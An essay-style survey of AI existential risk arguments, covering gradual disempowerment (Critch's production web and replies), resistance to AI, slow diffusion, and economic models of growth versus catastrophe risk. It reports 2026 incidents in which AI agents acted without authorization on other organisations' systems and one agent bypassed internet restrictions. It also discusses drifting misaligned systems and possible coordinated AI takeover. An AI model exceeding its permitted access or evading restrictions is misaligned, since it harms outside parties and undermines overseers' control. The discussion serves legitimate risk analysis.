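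The workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that it is hard to take the companies to court, because competition cases depend on whether consumers are worse off. The directors can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the facilities and can't shut them down. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

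Critch tells the story three times, with the same ending each time. In one version companies automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. In the third, the banks keep up with the companies and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the strict ones have to loosen theirs or fall behind. Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. A walker who gets distracted catches up with the rest, and it hardly matters who is in front. Changing the behaviour of one company, or one AI system, would therefore not be enough to change the outcome.

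Christiano described a slow scenario of his own in 2019, but in the comments under the post he asked why the shareholders fare so badly. He argued that a company that really served its owners would also automate everything, join the same network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains the production but not what happens to the proceeds, which the owners would want to spend on themselves. If oxygen ran short, an aligned system would work as hard to secure it as it does to secure electricity. An aligned chief executive would explain the situation to the board long before then.

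Critch worried that companies with no aim except growth would outcompete the rest. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. In his example, people save 99% of their income on average, while one person saves only 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. On the simplest model, where everyone earns the same return and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, it would fall by only about a third, which helps his case. Keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little in an economy that size.

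The calculation assumes equal returns, but Critch's companies win by being faster. If one person's wealth grows at half the average rate, that person becomes a hundred times richer while the economy grows ten-thousandfold, so their share falls to a hundredth of what it was. Even this is a loss of relative influence and not yet a threat to survival.

Critch answered the boardroom question by saying that the directors would already have told the automated chief executive to stop consulting them. Regular meetings keep the system close to what the directors want, but they are slow, and a company that holds them loses to companies that don't. The system may warn the directors that it will serve them less well without the meetings. They tell it to proceed without them anyway, while wishing that every other board would stop doing the same.

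Christiano called this misalignment. To him, a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and thinks it is unsafe to round numbers close to 1 up to 1, since 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero. A system that gets 9,999 decisions in 10,000 right will almost certainly get some wrong in a million. Whether those mistakes add up to a catastrophe depends on whether they tend in the same direction.

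Some of this is a dispute about words, with the same effect as the dispute over the Uber crash. The production web is largely a direct failure if the drifting chief executive counts as misaligned, and the deaths are a flow-through effect if it counts as aligned. But how much effort the checks take is a factual question. Another commenter suggested that Critch imagines a small team doing them in a couple of days, in which case a system that needs them is only slightly misaligned and good institutions could keep it on course. If the checks took a large fraction of the effort of training the system, Christiano's description would fit better, and fixing the system would make more sense than continuing to monitor it.

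The researcher Carl Shulman extended the argument from companies to governments. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year out of a world total of about $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers won't lie to them about an approaching catastrophe, their leaders will learn that they are about to die. Shulman thought this would motivate them as nuclear weapons do, and much more strongly than climate change does. He concluded that aligning each system reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk.

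### Good advice and a collective loss

Honest advice may not be enough if everyone receives it. Suppose two rival companies must each decide whether to keep their slow human checks. The table gives one company's payoff in invented units, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its checks | 3 | 1 |
| Company drops its checks | 4 | 2 |

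Each company gains one unit by dropping its checks, whatever its rival does. A loyal adviser will therefore recommend this to each of them, and both will end up with 2 units when they could have had 3 by both keeping their checks. They need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep, since better advice wouldn't help.

Shulman's point changes the payoff in the bottom right-hand corner, where both companies drop their checks. If everybody dies in that case, the payoff is 0 at most, so a company whose rival has dropped its checks does better to keep its own and accept the 1. But this works because there are only two players and either can prevent the disaster alone. With a thousand companies, one company can't prevent the disaster by keeping its checks, so it again does better to drop them. Governments can reduce the number of players by making rules for every company in their territory,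 so it matters a good deal that only a handful of states would have to agree.

Critch doubted that those states would act in time. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A faction that cares mainly about efficiency develops within one of them. It makes that culture more productive, but too gradually to alarm the leaders on either side into negotiating. By the time the other culture feels threatened, the faction is too influential to suppress, so the other culture lets a similar faction develop. Each faction does what its own culture seems to need, and together they overwhelm both cultures.

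Christiano asked for a concrete example. If America and China both have companies that make widgets, why would the two widget industries cooperate better than the two countries do? An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Critch suggested that automated companies might agree to charge each other less when both would benefit. But that is also a bargain, and if companies can learn to make such bargains, the governments' advisers presumably can too. They didn't reach agreement on this.

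Another participant described a hypothetical war between AI systems that are loyal to their own sides but bad at bargaining. Both governments wrongly believe the systems are competent and let them make threats that trigger automatically. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to systems that were so bad at forecasting the result. The participant replied that the systems' success in other fields might mislead the leaders.

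Critch gave at least a 10% chance that such a race between cultures would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. These figures don't quite compare the slow danger with the sudden one, because the second figure leaves out a sudden rebellion in which AI systems from several companies might act together. Shulman thought such a rebellion was a substantial possibility.

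Christiano's argument makes the slow route to extinction less likely, because the production web would lead there only if every adviser stayed silent or every owner ignored the advice. The argument is less reassuring about milder losses of influence, which leaders could survive and might even welcome. It also depends on people acting on honest warnings, and they have been slow to act on the ones climate scientists have given for decades.

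### Resistance

People also resist changes they dislike without any advice from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios leave this out. Jedlička finds that almost all the feedback in the accounts of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh makes matters worse. For example, job losses weaken people politically, which makes further job losses easier. Neither account includes much feedback in the other direction, where job losses lead to strikes, elections or new laws that slow the process down.

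Jedlička attributes this to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts. He prefers a metaphor from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. What they decide depends on how they interpret the invention. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe that it is failing and withdraw their money. Likewise, Jedlička remarks, it matters less whether AI really caused a company's layoffs than whom the public blames for them. (If so, people may resist fiercely and still correct the wrong thing.)

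Jedlička gives several examples of people resisting new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Activists have since gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. He can imagine two hostile blocs, people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost their work or independence to it.

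He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. This is a fair objection to the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that disempowerment would be global and permanent. The objection would be much weaker if strict countries had to relax their rules to keep up, as they do in the third version of Critch's story.

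Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI changes politics so much that it redirects AI development. This could happen before such AI arrives and might prevent it from arriving.

He accepts that resistance may fail. Some of his paths still end in disempowerment, and a government that crushes a revolt may be more secure than before. He also doesn't rule out an AI takeover. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but he warns against survivorship bias, since past escapes don't guarantee another when the technology may be smarter than the people resisting it.

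His own precedents are mixed. The direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, as he acknowledges, and the machines stayed. The protesters also lived when employers and governments needed ordinary people's work, a condition Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. His criticism therefore seems strongest for the early stages of a gradual scenario, when people still have something to withhold. Conflict is also dangerous in itself, since a civil war over AI could increase existential risk even though it would count as negative feedback in his sense.

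### Time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI will have little effect.

They distinguish the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products companies build with it. They also distinguish both from adoption by particular users and from diffusion, the wider process in which organisations, laws and habits change. Invention can be fast while diffusion takes decades. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power had still made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners saw large gains only after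 they redesigned their buildings around the production line and reorganised the work.

Diffusion is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool for predicting sepsis had done well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

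By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the writer Derek Thompson's observation that growth was still average and unemployment still below 5%.

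Time helps if institutions learn from their mistakes, and Narayanan and Kapoor give examples where they did. The flash crash of 2010, which Critch and Krueger took as a warning about interacting systems, led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers that halt it automatically. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation forced them to bear the costs. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

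People who argue that slow harm gets corrected also offer social media as a counter-example. Critics have blamed its recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but market forces haven't fixed these problems and regulators have been slow. When a car crashes, people can usually connect the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The causes of social media's alleged harms are very hard to establish, and researchers still disagree about them. Most of the slow harms that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe look more like those of social media than like a car crash.

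Slow diffusion can even make correction harder. Jedlička gives the example of fossil fuels and combustion engines, whose effect on the climate became clear only after economies depended on them. If people can't recognise a slow harm at the start, they have less time to respond than its pace suggests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't support the view that sudden loss of control is the larger danger. They think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea, and they call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. They write that if AI is normal technology, inequality, lost trust and the decay of democracy become far more important than the catastrophic risks, though these harms are unlikely to be existential. Someone who believes that AI will soon be able to overpower humanity can't easily use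 their argument that institutions will have decades to adapt.

Their conclusion also excludes military AI. In a later essay, they write that slow diffusion protects people from sudden job losses but not from misuse, since an attacker needn't wait for organisations to change. They call governments' efforts to make society more resilient "underwhelming", so even they don't assume that institutions will make good use of the time slow diffusion gives them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The comparison with electricity is weak because electric motors couldn't redesign the factory, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might do much of that work itself.

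### The record of 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested whether people correct AI when it goes wrong. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their AI agents had acted without authorization and affected other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its systems' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

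The pauses did not end the problem. In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

Employees also called for restraint in a letter entitled *Pacing the Frontier*, and Illinois passed an audit law. In late September six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The European Union, meanwhile, postponed duties it had already enacted. Companies now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to meet the rules for high-risk uses, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

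The companies reacted within weeks to harm they could trace to their own products, which gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. But the incidents also count against one of their arguments. They expected people to trust a system with serious tasks only after it had proved itself in minor ones, so that its faults would show while it could do little damage. These agents affected outsiders although nobody had authorized them to.

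Yudkowsky and Soares can cite the same incidents as evidence that developers don't fully control their systems. But the developers could stop those systems, so the incidents provide little evidence about a system too capable for anyone to stop.

The pauses were responses to direct failures, the kind of danger this view ranks as larger, so they are evidence that people can correct early and limited versions of that danger. The view also depends on people correcting slow social harm, and the European delay is more relevant to that. The high-risk rules cover uses of AI in areas such as hiring and education, where harm would tend to build up without drawing much attention. Legislators wrote those rules without waiting for a disaster, which is evidence of foresight, but then delayed them. The rules weren't repealed, and there may have been good practical reasons for the delay, but it shows that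 precautions can be postponed when no incident makes them urgent.

An incident is easy to act on because it has a date, a victim and a company that can switch something off. A gradual loss of influence may have none of these. The record of responses is also biased, because it contains only harms that people noticed. If ten harms were under way, and people noticed and responded to only the five that caused incidents, a list of known harms would show a response to every one.

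People can sometimes discover slow harm without a disaster. Scientists found the damage to the ozone layer by studying the atmosphere, and governments then agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible. They could measure the damage and trace it to a short list of products. By contrast, there is no agreed measure of how much influence people have over their economy and government. An honest AI adviser of the kind Christiano describes might notice people losing that influence, but somebody would have to ask it and be willing to act on the answer.

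## The case that indirect benefits outweigh the harm

An AI adviser that warned people they were losing influence would be an indirect benefit of AI, and optimists expect many more. AI could also make people richer, better informed and better at cooperating, which might protect them from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that have little to do with AI. If this protection is large enough, AI could make humanity safer overall even though it brings some dangers of its own.

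### Wealth and the ability to solve problems

Karnofsky made the general argument in a 2013 post on the GiveWell blog. He wrote that as people become wealthier, better informed and more capable, they gain the means and the motive to tackle problems they couldn't have worked on before. His example was GiveWell itself, which its founders could start because earlier progress had given them an education, some security and the technology to reach donors, and because other people had already dealt with problems that would otherwise have needed their attention.

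Karnofsky's evidence was mostly historical. Quality of life has improved on nearly every measure since the Industrial Revolution, and rich countries do better than poor ones on nearly all of them. Some feared side effects of technology also turned out to be temporary. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, rose sharply in the middle of the twentieth century and later fell to much lower levels. Karnofsky thought that solving such problems often took campaigning and regulation, and he guessed that wealth makes people better at organising these efforts. He allowed that humanity might be safer from global catastrophes if it had never developed technology, but given that it has, he thought "a faster rate seems safer than a slower rate from here".

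Ord objected in the comments that a correlation between wealth and good lives doesn't show that wealth caused them. He was fairly sure that each causes the other, but he based this on general life experience, not the correlation. His calculation about world output suggested that even if wealth does cause welfare, the effect could be small. He added that trying to speed up growth in poor countries was the main failure in the history of aid, while trying to improve health had been hugely successful. Karnofsky called the evidence on growth inconclusive, because countries with more obstacles to growth tend to attract more aid. He agreed that his post was far from conclusive about either the causes or the size of the effect.

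Welfare can also improve without making human survival more likely. Child mortality and income both improved during the decades when states built enough nuclear weapons to destroy one another's cities, and a near miss would not have shown up in either statistic. Karnofsky's history is therefore good evidence that development improves lives, but rather weak evidence that it makes extinction less likely. His example of Problems X and Y shows how one success could lead to a bigger one, but he had to assume the rate at which this happens. Economists have since tried to model directly how wealth affects safety.

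### A model in which growth leads to safety

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020 that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing this. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), he argues that richer people value their lives more relative to further consumption, so a society that grows faster moves resources into safety sooner. In his account, annual risk first rises and then falls, like pollution in many industrialising countries, and faster growth makes it fall sooner.

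Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, simplified the model. Write A for the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x for the fraction that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it on things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous production methods. The annual risk of catastrophe, δ, is

δ = kA^α x^β

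where k is a constant and α and β say how strongly risk responds to technology and to consumption. In their main simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, and halving x cuts the risk to a quarter. Suppose technology doubles and people put the entire gain into safety. Their consumption stays the same, x falls by half, and the annual risk ends up at half its old level. This works whenever β is greater than α. If it isn't, technology creates danger faster than people can buy protection, and they can survive only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

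Long-term survival requires that humanity can afford safety and that the annual risk keeps falling. A constant annual risk of 0.1% gives civilisation a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the sum of all future annual risks is finite.

Whether people choose to spend enough for that depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling. A planner who weighs consumption against risk will then give up more and more consumption for safety, because extra consumption adds little welfare while the future is still worth a great deal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that long-run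 survival is possible if and only if γ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the annual risk falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow for long-run survival because the sum of the annual risks grows without limit. They use a γ of 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

When survival is possible, acceleration makes it more likely because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and have more reason to protect a richer future. This holds even if policymakers care little about distant generations. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain eventually, because people would face the same annual risk forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably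 end in catastrophe.

In the simulation, the present annual risk is 0.1%, it starts to fall around 2050, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving. A ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because more than nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after 2050, and the leap skips only the next ten years. Permanently doubling the growth rate would raise the chance of survival to at least 81%, because it would at least halve the time spent at every future level of technology, and therefore the sum of all future annual risks.

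These results limit how much risk AI can carry and still improve the odds of survival. If AI provides the ten-year leap but also carries a one-time risk of causing a catastrophe, that risk must be below about 1.1%. If AI permanently doubles growth instead, the limit is about 19%. Ord's estimate of the risk from unaligned AI, 1 in 10, lies between the two. The optimistic case therefore holds only if AI speeds up progress for a very long time or is much less dangerous than Ord thinks.

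### Who buys the safety

The model has a single planner who chooses the best level of safety for everyone. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, a commenter named Carl objected that rivalry and fear of conquest, rather than low consumption, drive the dangerous spending. Two hostile states can both be rich and still build weapons that neither would want if the other did not exist, and growth also funds those weapons.

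AI might prevent the safety spending that the model relies on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an economy run by AI systems whose values people can no longer change. If those values became fixed before anyone realised that rising consumption was increasing the risk, the systems might underestimate the danger and spend none of the economy's growing wealth on reducing it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their planner is idealised, and they give an example in which acceleration is fatal. In it, some safety measures improve with time rather than technology, which might happen if laws and international trust took a fixed number of years to develop. Annual risk equals the level of technology divided by the square of the years elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, total risk is finite. If it grows with time to the power 1.5, total risk is infinite and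 survival is impossible. They say a slowdown would reduce total risk in their main model only if a policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

The model seems more convincing on the direction of spending than on its timing. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the health share of spending and research on alternative energy have both risen sharply. These trends fit the idea that richer societies pay more for safety, though the paper takes this as a reason to give safety more weight relative to faster growth, which isn't the lesson Aschenbrenner drew. But in the simulation, people should spend nothing on existential safety until about 2050. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing and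 show that a slightly different risk function removes it without changing the long-run result.

### How much risk growth is worth

Some optimists would accept a higher chance of extinction in exchange for a much better life if humanity survives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, works out how much extra risk would be worth accepting. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says the 1% figure is completely made up.

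Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. In his model, people should keep using AI until that ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction, which here is ten. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and people accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, Jones's formula gives about eight years and an 8% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the target ratio is five, below the current six, so people shouldn't use the AI at all.

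In a second model, people face the whole risk at once, when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk they would accept in each model.

| γ | First model, 1% a year | Second model, 10% growth | Second model, infinite consumption | Second model, 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the second model) | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

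Once γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, reaches 2, even infinite consumption adds little to welfare, because welfare has an upper limit. Longer lives add much more. If AI halves mortality, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years, and people would accept more than a one in four chance of extinction in exchange. Jones explains that dying of cancer and dying in a catastrophe are "in the same units", so the benefit of lower mortality doesn't shrink as people get richer.

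This is a strong argument that people could reasonably choose a dangerous technology, but not that the technology would protect them, because none of the benefits in the table lowers the chance of extinction. Jones treats the certain death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. He notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lower the limits. His model also leaves out safety research, which might make it better to wait and use the same AI later at less risk.

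γ plays much the same role in both sets of models. When it is high, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's society is willing to pay for safety, and Jones's is unwilling to take risks for growth. An optimist who expects people to become more careful as they get richer should therefore expect them to become more careful about AI too.

### Risk per year and risk per step

In the growth model, getting through a dangerous period faster helps because risk accumulates over time. If the risk is 0.2% a year, the total over a century is about 18%, and shortening the period to 50 years cuts it to about 9.5%. The risk of nuclear war plausibly accumulates in this way, since somebody might use large arsenals in any year that they exist.

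But each new technology brings some danger, however long people take to reach it. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where any ball might destroy whoever draws it. Twenty draws with a 1% risk each carry a total risk of about 18%, and drawing twice as quickly doesn't change that total. Stopping after ten would cut it to just under 10%.

Speed could also make each step more dangerous, for example if people had less time to test one invention before the next arrived. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making annual risk proportional to the pace of development raised to some power. If the power is 1, pace doesn't affect the risk of each step, and if it is 2, going twice as fast makes each step twice as risky.

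| | Over 100 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% risk each year | 18% | 9.5% |
| 20 inventions, 1% risk each | 18% | 18% |
| 20 inventions, with risk per invention proportional to pace | 18% | 33% |

Good policy can also help with the steps. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects people from every biological experiment under way, so the same spending covers more experiments when they happen at the same time. Safety equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once a society has started paying for safety, shared protection such as wastewater monitoring can make acceleration reduce risk even when speed makes each step somewhat more dangerous. Before that point, acceleration reduces risk only if the power is below 1.

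*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version of the paper, reaches a more careful form of the optimistic conclusion, that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that rate may also be finite, because faster growth can raise the risk of the steps while shortening the exposure. The newsletter concludes that a pause merely lengthens exposure, which goes further than the paper does.

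Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two risks of AI development. Having a given model in the world carries a risk that accrues each month, while training a stronger one carries a risk that depends only on how far developers go. Slowing down adds months of the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, so it slightly raises the total risk unless people use the time to learn something. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Whether slower research lowers the total risk depends on how the hazards behave and how productive safety work is, not on people's preferences.

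Gan's scenario suggests that the gain from learning could be large. Gan starts from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that going from automated programming to superhuman AI at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. In Gan's alternative, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development schedule a few months late. Because its computing power has grown by then, it can keep to that schedule with a smaller share and use some of the rest for more safety work. In one version, this lowers the risk to 8%. The plan works only if safety research is productive enough, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive it is.

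Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how much risk such a delay would add. They leave about 7 percentage points of existential risk this century for everything except unaligned AI, or 0.07 points a year if the risk is evenly spread. Even if AI eliminated all of that risk the day it arrived, a year's delay would still lower total risk if it reduced the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9%. So the danger of stagnation, which is the core of the growth argument, isn't by itself much of a reason to hurry with AI. Optimists would do better to argue that the year would be wasted, or that a less careful rival would catch up.

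### Speeding up the helpful tools

A narrower proposal avoids much of this difficulty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner remark that encouraging vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) apply the same idea to uses of AI. They call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but they think some applications would help people deal with that risk and that the arrival of these applications could be meaningfully sped up.

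They describe three groups of applications. The first helps people see what is coming and plan for it. For instance, a good AI assistant might stop a leader from making a catastrophic decision in a crisis that is moving too fast to follow. The second group helps people cooperate, for example through automated negotiation between companies or states. A system that found an agreement and helped both sides commit to it might keep the two rivals from dropping their safety checks.

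The third group targets particular risks. Its examples include better information security and automating AI safety research (quoted in Dougherty, 2025, *forethought's new post is pretty GSAI pilled (not in those words)*, a mailing list post). If developers automate safety research early enough relative to capabilities research, safety techniques might keep up with increasingly complex systems, which could determine whether people keep control of them.

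The order in which technologies arrive affects the total risk here even when their speed doesn't. Suppose a defensive tool halves the risk of every invention that comes after it. If it arrives before the first of the twenty inventions, which carry a 1% risk each, the total risk falls from 18% to 9.5%. If it arrives after the tenth, the total falls to 14%, and if it arrives after the twentieth, it does not reduce the risk. These figures don't depend on how many years the series takes.

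It also explains why somebody might work hard to get a tool a year early. Suppose the tool removes a quarter of whatever risk people face while they have it. In an ordinary year with a risk of 0.2%, having the tool would reduce risk by 0.05 percentage points. If 10 points of risk from AI fall within two years, the extra year would reduce risk by more than one point. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accordingly recommend that people who work on existential risk shift towards speeding up important applications and prepare for a world in which cognitive work is plentiful.

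One difficulty with the proposal is that people may use a tool in ways its makers did not intend. A system that helps two governments reach a treaty could help two companies fix prices, and one that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, whether attacker or defender. Work on these tools may also improve AI in general and bring the dangerous steps closer. If the defensive tool in the example also made each later invention easier to misuse, and so doubled its risk, that would exactly cancel the tool's benefit.

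Companies also have commercial reasons to build many of these tools. Businesses will pay for better forecasts and security, so a philanthropist who funds them may speed them up by only a few weeks. Philanthropists can probably make more difference where the buyers are governments that don't yet know what they need, or where the benefit is spread so widely that nobody in particular will pay for it, as with a treaty to slow a race. In these cases, somebody also has to persuade the people in charge to use the tool once it exists.

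## The case that long-run indirect effects fade or cannot be predicted

Sceptics doubt that AI's indirect effects will last, and that anyone can tell in advance whether they are good or bad. Optimists and pessimists about these effects both tend to assume both things. The effects might not last because, for example, a tool that helps governments cooperate does good only while they use it, and damage to politics does harm only until somebody repairs it. The two doubts are separate, since an effect can be easy to predict but brief, or permanent but impossible to judge.

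### How long an effect lasts

Suppose an effect is worth v a year, and every year there is the same chance, r, that something cancels it. It then lasts 1/r years on average, so its expected total is about v/r. That is 100 years' worth of the effect if r is 1%, and 10,000 years' worth if r is 0.01%.

Suppose a company's recommendation algorithm polarises a country. A later reform might undo the damage. A competitor might also have released a similar algorithm a year later anyway, in which case the first company made a difference for only that year. Rival AI companies often release similar systems within months of one another, so the indirect effects of a single release may fade quickly, even if the effects of AI deployment as a whole last for generations.

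Fading is less reassuring when survival is at stake, because a temporary effect can cause a permanent loss. Suppose polarisation adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction in every year that it lasts. If r, the chance that it ends in a given year, is 1%, it lasts a century on average and adds about one percentage point. If r is 10%, it lasts a decade on average and adds about a tenth of a point. Quick repair keeps the total risk small, but polarisation can still lead to extinction before it is repaired.

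The philosopher Christian Tarsney builds on the same idea in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. To test it, he compares two $1 million grants. He values the first, for public health in poor countries, at 10,000 years of healthy life. The second funds work on existential risk, such as research on new pathogens, and he counts only the benefits that come more than a thousand years from now.

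Tarsney first estimates p, the amount by which the second grant raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumes that if everybody worked on nothing else for that thousand years, they could raise the chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so he sets p at two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this is almost certainly far too low, and uses it to bias his estimate against longtermism.

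In his model, r is the yearly chance of an event after which it no longer matters whether humanity got through the first thousand years. For example, a later catastrophe might destroy civilisation, or, if humanity had died out, another species or an alien civilisation might take its place.

If people stay on Earth, the value of the second grant is roughly p × v/r, where v is the yearly value of civilisation. If they settle other stars, the number of stars they can reach grows with the cube of time, and the formula becomes

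value = p × ∫ (v + w·n(t)) e^(−rt) dt

where w is the yearly value of each settled star and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the effect by then. Because n(t) grows with t³, the value can rise with 1/r⁴ instead of 1/r, so making r ten times smaller can make the grant ten thousand times more valuable. The last two columns of the table give its value as a multiple of the public health grant.

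| Yearly chance of cancellation | Years' worth of a constant effect | Value if people stay on Earth | Value if they settle the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

With settlement, the risk grant is the better choice if r is below about 0.0135% a year. Without settlement, r has to be below about 1.2 in 100 million, which is very demanding for a civilisation on one planet. But that threshold depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If p is one in ten billion and the future solar system holds a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the threshold rises to 0.6% a year.

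Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the model itself. If there is a one in a thousand chance of settlement, and a one in a thousand chance that r is as low as one in a million, the risk grant is already worth about 47 times as much as the other. So longtermism passes his test, but perhaps only for people willing to base their decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and he thinks there are reasonable grounds to worry about doing so.

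He also concludes that reforms of institutions or values probably have a higher r than reductions in extinction risk, because later generations can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it later if the first attempt fails. If he is right, an indirect effect of AI that leaves people alive but makes their institutions worse should usually count for less in the long run than one that kills them.

### Lock-in

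Advanced AI might itself lower r. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people in all areas.) The philosopher William MacAskill summarises and adds to their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

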